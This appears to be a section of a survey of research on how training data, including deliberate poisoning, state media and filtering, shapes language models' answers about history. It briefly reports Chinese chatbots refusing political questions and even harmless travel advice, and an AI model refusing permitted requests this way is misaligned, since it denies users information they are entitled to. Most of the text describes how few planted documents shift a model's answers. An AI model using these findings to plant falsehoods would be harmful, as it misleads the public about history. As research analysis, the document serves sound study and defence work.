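Poisoning researchers have studied removing text less than adding it, but others have removed text for other reasons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on a corpus filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of this knowledge but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. A general benchmark would therefore be no better at detecting the removal than it was at detecting the planted medical claims.

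O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and did so far better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. But the filtered models could use the relevant information when it was in the prompt. A chatbot with web search could therefore describe a removed historical event once it retrieved a good page about it, but not when it answered from its parameters alone.

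The resistance to retraining probably applies less to historical events. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on a technical field whose parts depend on one another, and 300 million tokens is more than anyone has written about most historical events. Teaching a model that a particular massacre took place, roughly when, and who carried it out should need much less text. Teaching it how the massacre affected later politics might take longer if the pages explaining those connections had also been removed.

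Removing a subject completely is also difficult. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment on passages that a model had never seen in their exact form, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model still completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word. A model can evidently reproduce a text from near copies or overlapping fragments. If a censor deleted every article titled with the name of a massacre, memoirs, obituaries and footnotes would still mention it, and the model might piece together part of the story from those.

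Training a model only on text from before a given year is a more thorough kind of removal. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained this way with different cut-off years, the earliest being 1913. The researchers wanted models without hindsight and did not intend to mislead anyone.

A model of this kind cannot detect what is missing from its training data. Before 1914, British writers often used "the Great War" for the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. If asked what caused the Great War, a model trained on their books could give a fluent answer about Napoleon, and a user who didn't know about the cut-off would see only a strange mistake. Similarly, a chatbot trained on data that omits one massacre might, when asked about it, describe a better-known one in the same region.

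Date limits are a poor model of censorship in one respect, because they remove an event together with all its consequences and so leave the remaining text consistent. If someone removed only the accounts of a famine, the corpus would still contain accounts of the later migration, the fall in population and the trials of officials. A tester could ask the chatbot to explain those consequences and check whether its explanations made sense without the famine.

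### How often a fact has to appear

None of these poisoning studies compared a famous event with an obscure one at the same dose. The best available evidence comes from experiments on repetition, which measure how much text must state a claim before a model learns it.

*Language Model Behavior* reports that models learn facts more slowly than grammar. It also describes the same link between frequency and accuracy that Gottesman and colleagues found in their models trained on Wikipedia. Experimenters can vary how often they insert a fact into the training text to test whether repetition itself improves accuracy.

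Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model from scratch on a corpus to which they had added questions from standard benchmarks with the correct answers. Inserting a question four times raised the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and inserting it 144 times raised accuracy by 19 points. Before training ended, the model forgot much of what it had learned from the questions inserted less often. A single false page about the Great Fire would probably leave no detectable trace in a model of this size.

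A second experiment added text about invented but realistic people and things. Every thousand training steps, software tested the model on the invented facts and adjusted how often they would appear from then on. The experiment altered 26 million tokens, about 0.012% of the corpus. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about these facts correctly. No true account competed with the invented one, so this is close to the easiest case for someone planting false history, which is making up an event that no other page mentions. Larger models tend to learn more from each example and would probably need less text.

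When true and false accounts do compete, the outcome may depend on whether the false ones agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

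where P is the probability that the model gives to a solution. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the wrong solutions contained unrelated random errors, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solutions even though they were no more common. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, showing no preference for the correct solutions. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes them more probable regardless of their content. With a different and very simple false rule, however, the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6%.

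Krestnikov also shows that comparing the correct answer with only one wrong answer, as many researchers do, exaggerates a model's preference for the truth. If the model spreads its remaining probability over a dozen wrong answers, the correct one is much more likely than any one of them. For the 86-million-parameter model, this comparison favoured the correct solution 87.4% of the time, although that solution's share of the probability was only 59.0%. Similarly, a model asked about the fire could rank 1666 above 1676 and still give most of its probability to other wrong years.

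Mathematics differs from history because a model can learn to work out the right solution from the problem, while no rule gives the year of a fire. The result still suggests that scattered mistakes are less dangerous than a coordinated falsehood. If careless errors put a different wrong year on each of a hundred pages, each year gains very little probability. If all hundred pages give 1676, they reinforce each other, and the model's answer may depend mostly on how often each version appears.

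The number of existing pages then matters a great deal. In the earlier example of an invented corpus, the 250 planted documents equalled the number of existing documents about an obscure event but were a tiny share of those about a famous one. If the planted documents all told the same false story, a model might give the two versions of the obscure event roughly equal probability, based on Krestnikov's results. Instruction tuning could weaken the planted version of either event, as it weakened the brand preferences. But it might weaken the true version of the obscure event just as much, because the tuning conversations are unlikely to mention that event.

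## Experiments that retrain existing models on false accounts

Other researchers continue training an existing model on false statements. The model has usually already learned the true version of each fact, so these experiments test whether new text can override it.

### Why the comparison needs a truthfully trained model

Retraining a model on any narrow body of text can make it worse at other things, even if every sentence is true. A change in its answers before and after retraining may therefore not be due to false content. To isolate that effect, researchers need a matched control, a second copy of the model trained in the same way on the same amount of truthful text. Only the difference between the two copies can be due to the falsehood.

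Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that comparing a model's accuracy before and after false training can overstate the harm done by the falsehoods. They retrained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on text that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain, and another on matching text that gave Madrid. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, the original model scored 77.4%, the falsely trained copy 73.0%, and the truthfully trained copy 73.3%. Accuracy therefore fell by 4.4 points after false training and 4.1 after truthful training. In a second test, where the false text put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, the drops were 8.0 and 7.8 points.

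The MMLU benchmark also failed to detect the falsehood itself. Only six of its questions mention the spleen, and two are about its location. The copy trained on the falsehood answered both correctly, although it preferred the wrong side in all 12 of the researchers' own location tests.

In a more extreme case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on true capitals answered all 12 direct questions correctly, but when asked to choose between options A and B, it repeated a passage on all 768 prompts. A copy trained on false capitals gave unusable replies to 648 of the same prompts. Without the model trained on true capitals as a control, a researcher might well have blamed the false capitals for those replies.

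A single control run can also mislead. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the Madrid and Beijing training twice with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the text. In one repeat, the truthful copy scored 61.1%, about ten points below the falsely trained one. False text is very unlikely to have improved the model, so the gap probably comes from random variation between training runs.

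### Famous and obscure subjects at the same dose

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, retrained an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot to compare famous and obscure subjects at the same dose, a comparison none of the from-scratch experiments made. They collected Wikipedia pages and public articles on ten pairs of topics. Each pair matched a well-known subject with an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. In each text they changed one detail (a year, a place or a name) in the same way everywhere it appeared.

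Training the model on 200 altered samples raised its error rate on the changed detail by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known subjects and 53.6 for the obscure ones. The pattern held when the researchers mixed in enough clean text to reduce the altered text to 1–2% of the total.

The larger effect on obscure subjects is expected from the evidence on frequency. The effect on famous subjects is more surprising, since the web holds an enormous amount of text about Nvidia. The model's pretraining included that text, but the retraining data contained little or none of it to offset the altered samples. The same 200 samples would probably have much less effect in a pretraining corpus, where they would be mixed in with the true pages.

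Peng and colleagues also compared their method with scattering random errors through the texts. For the same number of samples, their consistent change raised the error rate by about a third more than random errors did on well-known subjects, and two thirds more on obscure ones. This fits Krestnikov's finding that models are more likely to learn a coordinated falsehood than unrelated mistakes.

The experiment's main weakness is that it measured errors against the model before retraining, not against a copy retrained on true accounts. A model may forget obscure facts sooner than famous ones whatever it is trained on, so the false accounts may not explain the whole gap between 34.9 and 53.6 points.

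### True and false versions in different proportions

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied how often the training text gave the false version of a fact. They chose 52 well-established facts, a few of them historical, and paired each with a plausible false answer. One false answer put the end of the First World War in 1922, and another named the Lusitania instead of the Titanic as the ship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1912. The training passages imitated news reports, encyclopedia entries, academic prose, forum posts and social media. The researchers retrained four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on only these passages, with up to about 240,000 tokens for each fact.

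When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were false, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for any share of false passages from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results don't support that at 50%. The shares of false passages are measured against the mentions of a fact in the new text, not against a whole corpus.

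At every dose, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. More false text mainly turned correct answers into false ones rather than making the models vaguer. At the 50% dose, the new text favoured neither version, but the models probably still gave the true answer somewhat more often than the false one, because pretraining had given the truth a modest advantage.

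The models' preferences also flipped abruptly, after staying stable for long stretches of training. A developer could test a model partway through retraining, find every date correct, and still end up with a model that gave false ones.

Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to contradict Peng and colleagues. But the facts in the newer study were all fairly well known, and the two teams measured the change differently. The paired topics are better evidence on obscure history because the researchers chose them to differ in how well known they were.

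To find where in the network the change appeared, the team measured which answer the model favoured after each layer, or stage of calculation between prompt and output. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the middle layers on average showed no strong preference for either answer. In the models trained on mostly false text, a clear preference for the falsehood emerged from about layer 25 onwards. In the model trained on 10% false text, the true answer also emerged most strongly in the late layers, so these may be where a model settles on any answer, true or false.

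The researchers then copied the internal state of a clean model into the retrained one, one layer at a time. This restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. It worked best in the late layers and less well where the retrained model strongly favoured the falsehood. The result is weaker evidence about where the change lies than it seems, because a late layer of the clean model already contains most of its finished answer. The method is also not a practical repair, since anyone who has the clean model can use that model instead.

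The change carried over only partly to Russian. After training in English, the models gave fewer correct answers to the same questions in Russian. In English they gave the planted answer more often, but in Russian more of their answers were neither the correct one nor the planted one. Someone who tested such a model only in Russian might therefore notice that it had become less accurate about history without discovering the planted answers.

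The team also gave the models a question together with the false answer and asked for an explanation. One model wrote that the Lusitania belonged to the White Star Line and sank on its first voyage with the loss of more than 1,500 people, which is true of the Titanic. After longer training, the explanations broke down into repetition. Churina and colleagues take the earlier, fluent explanations as a sign that the falsehood had altered the model's knowledge and not just its wording. But the prompt contained the false answer, so a model that had never seen the false passages might have defended it too. Other researchers use a harder test of how deeply a model holds an implanted fact, challenging the model about it.

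The paper's claim that false text damaged the models' common sense is also doubtful. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the 3-billion-parameter models lost up to about 18 percentage points. A control trained on text without falsehoods lost 15 to 17 points by the later stages of its training. The researchers call the control's decline milder, and it was more gradual, but the eventual loss was nearly the same. The 7-billion-parameter models lost more, but they had no such control.

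### A game played with capital cities

People often ask a chatbot to write a summary, compare two events or judge a claim, and each of these tasks may depend on a fact they haven't asked about directly. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game to test whether a planted falsehood affects these tasks.

Suppose a model was trained on text that gives Berlin as the capital of France. A board shows eight city cards, including Paris and Berlin. A simple program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", with a different group of four each time. The program never shows the model the whole board, and the model's training included no examples of the game. The program then picks the card that best fits the seven answers. The groups overlap so that one wrong answer can't change the result. The program always follows the same rule, so its choice can change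 only if the model's answers change.

The researchers also checked directly whether the model gave Paris or Berlin the higher probability after unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is". The table gives the results for eight models after training on 1,000 false statements per country. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, although the largest model uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters at a time.

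| Model | False capital preferred, direct question | False card picked: truthful control | False card picked: false training | True card picked: truthful control | True card picked: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
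| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

On direct questions the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the truthful controls. The form of the question seems to explain much of this gap. When the smallest model had to rank all eight cities, it still put the false one first 94.5% of the time. When it had to say whether the capital was in a group of four, its answer was consistent with the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for the truthfully trained copies. The planted sentences all named a capital outright, and the model had much more trouble using that information when the question took a different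 form. A chatbot might likewise date the Great Fire to 1676 when asked for the year but still answer correctly when asked whether it happened before 1670.

Gemma also made mistakes other than choosing the planted false answer. Its share of correct choices fell by 26.4 points, while its share of choices for the planted answer rose by only 10.3. If some of the seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the card that fits best may be Rome. A tester who looked only for the planted answer would miss these mistakes.

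False training could change a model's choices in the game even when the model still answered the direct question correctly. In a test with 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each kept the true capital on the direct question in 15 of 33 cases. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, these 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct choice to the planted one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. The direct question recorded only which capital was ahead, and in the smaller model the true capital's average lead had almost disappeared.

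The amounts of false text used in this test also help explain why answers flip so suddenly. The training text for the two smallest models kept 465 true statements about each country, so 500 false ones made up 52% of the mentions and 1,000 made up 68%. At 52%, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases, and at 68% they preferred it in all of them. A fairly small change in the balance of the text can therefore reverse almost every answer if a tester records only which version the model prefers.

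Comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers can also miss false statements. In three of the models, some written replies asserted the false capital even though the true one had the higher probability, but the opposite never happened. Zhang and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues, relied on such comparisons for the models they trained from scratch, so they may have underestimated how often those models would state a planted claim.

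Stating one falsehood can also lead a model to state another. When asked only for France's currency, one model trained on false information correctly answered the euro. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote London and then the pound sterling. Only four prompts, all for the same trained model, met the researchers' strict conditions for this test, so the result shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a false date for a battle might then name the wrong commander.

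### The Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also ran an experiment on a real event, the closest of these experiments to altered history. On 6 January 2020, during Australia's severe bushfire season, New South Wales police reported legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences. Many of these were minor, and the total included cautions. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts turned this into a claim that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The experiment used text that people had really published, as did a separate study that retrained a model on Chinese state-scripted news.

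The researchers retrained one set of models on passages from the false posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text, with three training runs for each. The paper's appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, though the main text names a newer Qwen version. The false passages came to 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the retraining text. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor contained about a hundred times as much text.

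The team then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of the 36 answers said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 false claims were in response to the ten prompts that didn't mention arson. The three runs with false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 false claims out of 12 answers each, while no control run produced more than one.

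Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183. Others claimed 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a check for 183 would have missed the other eight answers. To find out what had taught the models the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Claim in the training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
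|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 42% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The models learned the false story from the wording even when the number was right. This is the more worrying result for contested history, because most disputes are about causes and blame. Someone could rewrite an account of a famine to blame a different party without changing any of the dates or death tolls.

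Models trained on the corrected posts also gave inaccurate answers. They learned what police had done, but half of their answers gave the wrong number of people charged, often 14 instead of 24.

In another test, the researchers asked each model how many people had been charged over deliberate fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100, as a planner might before deciding on a response. Among models trained on the false posts, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 early in training to 3 of 48 late in training. But wrong decisions, counted across both limits, rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because many of the models had switched to 133, which is also above both limits. The false posts cannot account for all of this, since models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions. Models trained on corrected posts made the fewest wrong decisions, 48.

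### Training on the truth afterwards

Further training on accurate text may not remove a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on the capital cities by continuing to train a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters on true geography that did not mention the affected countries. The number of prompts answered with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Graf and colleagues had found that instruction tuning removed most of a planted brand preference, but their falsehoods were a much smaller share of the training text.

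Training on the correct capitals worked better on direct questions. Where the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones, it restored the models' preference for the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. But the true capital's lead over the false one remained much smaller than in the truthfully trained copies that received the same extra training. The models also picked the true card in 82.7% of games, down from 88.8% before the correction, though some of the truthful copies did badly as well.

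Where false statements had entirely replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing among eight. Before the correction they had picked it in 81–94% of games. Truthfully trained copies that received the same correction scored 88.4%. The corrected models' answers to the group questions had become almost random rather than reverting to the planted capitals, which they chose on just 25 of 825 boards.

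Nobody has explained this collapse, and it may be limited to one small model. The researchers planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact, but six failed a competence test before any false training began. In two of the remaining three, the truthful copies also got worse during the later training. Still, a developer who repairs a date would be unwise to check the repair only by asking for the date.

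When the team added a correct explanation of the police categories to the bushfire models' prompt, the claim about arson arrests disappeared from all 12 answers they tested, though three still gave a wrong number. Retrieving an accurate page might therefore hide a falsehood that remains in a model's parameters. The team did not try to retrain the models on the truth.

### How the doses compare with real training

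An outsider could not make false text as high a share of a large model's pretraining data as it was in these experiments. False statements made up about 35% of the retraining text for the two smallest models in the capital-city game. Even the bushfire experiment's 1.76% would be 104 billion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. The false text also came last, so in most tests no later training could weaken its effect. Several of the models were already chatbots when the researchers retrained them on plain text, whereas developers usually train on plain text first.

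Another reason for caution is that most of the models were small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The main tests also used only three to five training runs per condition, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat.

These shares of false text are more realistic for an organisation that adapts an existing model to its own small collection. The bushfire experiment used 256,000 tokens of retraining text in total, about the length of two novels. If a museum or ministry retrained a chatbot on an archive of that size, someone with access to the archive would need to alter only a few pages to reach the same share.

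## Evidence from chatbots in public use

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release their training text, so outsiders can't compare one of these chatbots with a copy trained on different text. To learn whether manipulated text already affects these chatbots, researchers have to combine indirect evidence. They can look for the text in open corpora, test whether commercial models have memorised it, and check whether the models' answers favour the same views as the text.

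### Six studies of state media

The most thorough investigation is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. Five of its six studies concern China, where the central government writes some news articles itself and directs newspapers to print them. The researchers used 530,694 of these scripted articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call both sets of articles "state-coordinated media".

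In the first study, they searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted a web page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The keywords included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so some of these pages probably deal with history.

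Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the text. The paper also reports that the matching pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares text found anywhere on the web with the pages of a single website. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

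Researchers can't tell from an open corpus what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the second study tested their models for memorised text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases common in other Chinese web text. The state phrases were also harder to predict, so the models were probably not just guessing stock endings.

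These rates don't measure how much state text the models learned from, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. A model that completes a slogan also doesn't necessarily give answers that agree with it, since it could have learned the slogan from an article that quoted it to criticise it.

The third study tested whether such text can change answers. The researchers retrained Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics from the same years, and a third on general Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles served much like a matched control, separating the effect of the government's scripts from that of Chinese news in general.

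All the versions then received the same instruction tuning in English. For questions in Chinese, retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on general web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

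This slant survived instruction tuning, whereas most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted did not. But the dose of slanted text was far larger, and the model had learned almost nothing else in Chinese that could offset it. The new text also came after the original pretraining, as in other retraining experiments. Waight and colleagues therefore describe the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim that commercial training works the same way.

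The effect of the scripted articles was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share tokens with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that the nine research assistants comparing them could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China and in 52.8% of comparisons on other subjects, which is close to chance.

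The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more chatbots. The answer to the question in Chinese was more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Larger models were therefore no less affected. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

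This difference could have causes other than state media. People writing in Chinese may write more favorably about China without any government involvement, and a company may tune its chatbot differently for each language. The fifth study found the same pattern using real questions from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. This makes it more likely that the slant reaches ordinary users, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

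The last study went beyond China to cover 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked each model about a country's leaders and institutions in both that language and English. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language differed little or were slightly more critical.

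This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online. The researchers checked that the pattern was specific to each language's own country by also asking about the United States and China.

The six studies provide much stronger evidence together than separately. State text is in an open corpus, commercial models have memorised phrases from it, training on similar text shifts a small model's answers, and commercial models lean in the direction these findings would predict. The weakest inference is from the small model to the commercial ones, because nobody has trained a commercial model without the state text to see whether the slant disappears.

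The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were accurate. A chatbot could describe Mao's land reforms warmly or harshly whether or not it got the dates right. The slant still matters for contested history, because models in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment learned a misleading story from the wording alone.

Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintended. The Chinese government wrote the articles for human readers, and they ended up in training data because they were free and widely copied. This suggests what a deliberate campaign would need, although it isn't tampering itself. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mostly in one country.

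Most of the audited models date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues used the newest models available at publication to repeat the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the comparison of 37 countries, and they report on a companion website that the results held. They also repeated the retraining experiment with Llama 3.1. A company could remove the difference between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but the state text would still be in the training data.

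### State media in small languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much text in open training corpora comes from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages in the FineWeb corpora, or 58 million after removing copies from successive crawls. They separated outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from those under state control.

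The table shows some of the languages with the highest shares. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Language | Web pages from state media | Part of these from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
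| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

A controlled outlet may belong to a country other than the one where people speak its language. The labels date from 2025 and put the US Agency for Global Media, which funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, in the controlled group. Some of the controlled text in Uyghur or Belarusian may therefore be critical of Beijing or Minsk.

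State media accounts for 0.2% of the Chinese pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues matched. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched, 12% were on known government or news sites, so those sites held about 0.2% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX, close to the share that Li and colleagues found. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two teams used different corpora and lists of outlets. Copies on other sites could also make the reach of state text in small languages several times what the table suggests.

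In English, state media makes up between 0.2% and 0.6% of each crawl. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of those state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise to publishers that blocked web crawlers. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold from late 2024, while those from controlled outlets fell much less. A public broadcaster that blocks crawlers thus increases controlled outlets' share of the remaining news, even if no one has planted any text.

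The researchers also compared Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. Russian state media wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. English training text from these outlets would contain far more of the Russian version, because the comparison included 215,984 English articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones. The numbers in Russian and Ukrainian were much closer, at about 31,000 and 18,000. The Ukrainian outlets' English articles gave relatively more attention to the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine, so a model trained on few of them would have less material for learning Ukraine's account of the famine.

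These figures describe the text a model could learn from, but they don't show what it learned. Li and colleagues tested retrieval and didn't train any models on the articles. They gave four existing models state media articles along with questions about which country owns a disputed territory. The articles lowered the answers' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Answers in different languages diverged most when the model was given each country's own English articles, which the countries publish mainly for foreigners. Giving the model articles from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages but lowered their agreement with Wikipedia.

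### Missing text or imposed rules

A chatbot that says nothing about a massacre may never have learned of it, or its developer may have trained it not to answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to distinguish these causes. They asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government has censored online.

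When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. If gaps in Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused much less often in English. They refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups' refusal rates were also closer on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable.

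A refusal is better evidence than a wrong answer that a developer has imposed a rule on a model. A model that has seen no text about an event will often invent an answer, but a developer usually has to train it to decline. One Chinese model seemed to be following such a rule when it was asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist. It replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, then added that everyone should obey the law.

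Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Text missing from the training data is a plausible cause, though training the model to avoid the subject could also have produced the answer. The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in their rates of wrong answers than in their rates of refusal. DeepSeek was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan's rate of about 8% was within the American models' range of 6% to 10%.

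Rules can also affect subjects that seem harmless. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest this may be because nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao.

Comparing languages can't fully separate the effects of training text from those of later rules, since a Chinese developer may also filter its English text. Regulations that took effect in August 2023 cover both stages, requiring companies to use lawful training data, prevent banned content through screening and retraining, and pass a security assessment before release. The Chinese internet regulator said in an account of a 2025 enforcement campaign that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for web crawling. If the company did so to change what its model says about politics, this was tampering by removal, and outsiders could not have detected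 it from the answers alone.

Of the four Chinese models, only ChatGLM was released before the regulations took effect, and it had the lowest refusal rate. This is weak evidence that the regulations increased censorship, since it rests on one early model, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't establish causes. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese.

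### The dispute over the Pravda network

Evidence of deliberate outside campaigns to influence chatbots is more disputed. Since 2022, about 150 websites known as the Pravda network have republished claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, although one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably targeting AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

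NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) announced in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to the full report, which the AI Incident Database reposted, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of the 450 answers and gave no clear response in 18%. Only 56 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

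The 33% is an average over three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. People who ask neutral questions would probably see the false claims less often.

NewsGuard described the Pravda network as corrupting both the pages that chatbots retrieve and the text that models learn from, but NewsGuard's examples are evidence only of retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, on 6 March, so the article was too recent to have been in the chatbot's pretraining data.

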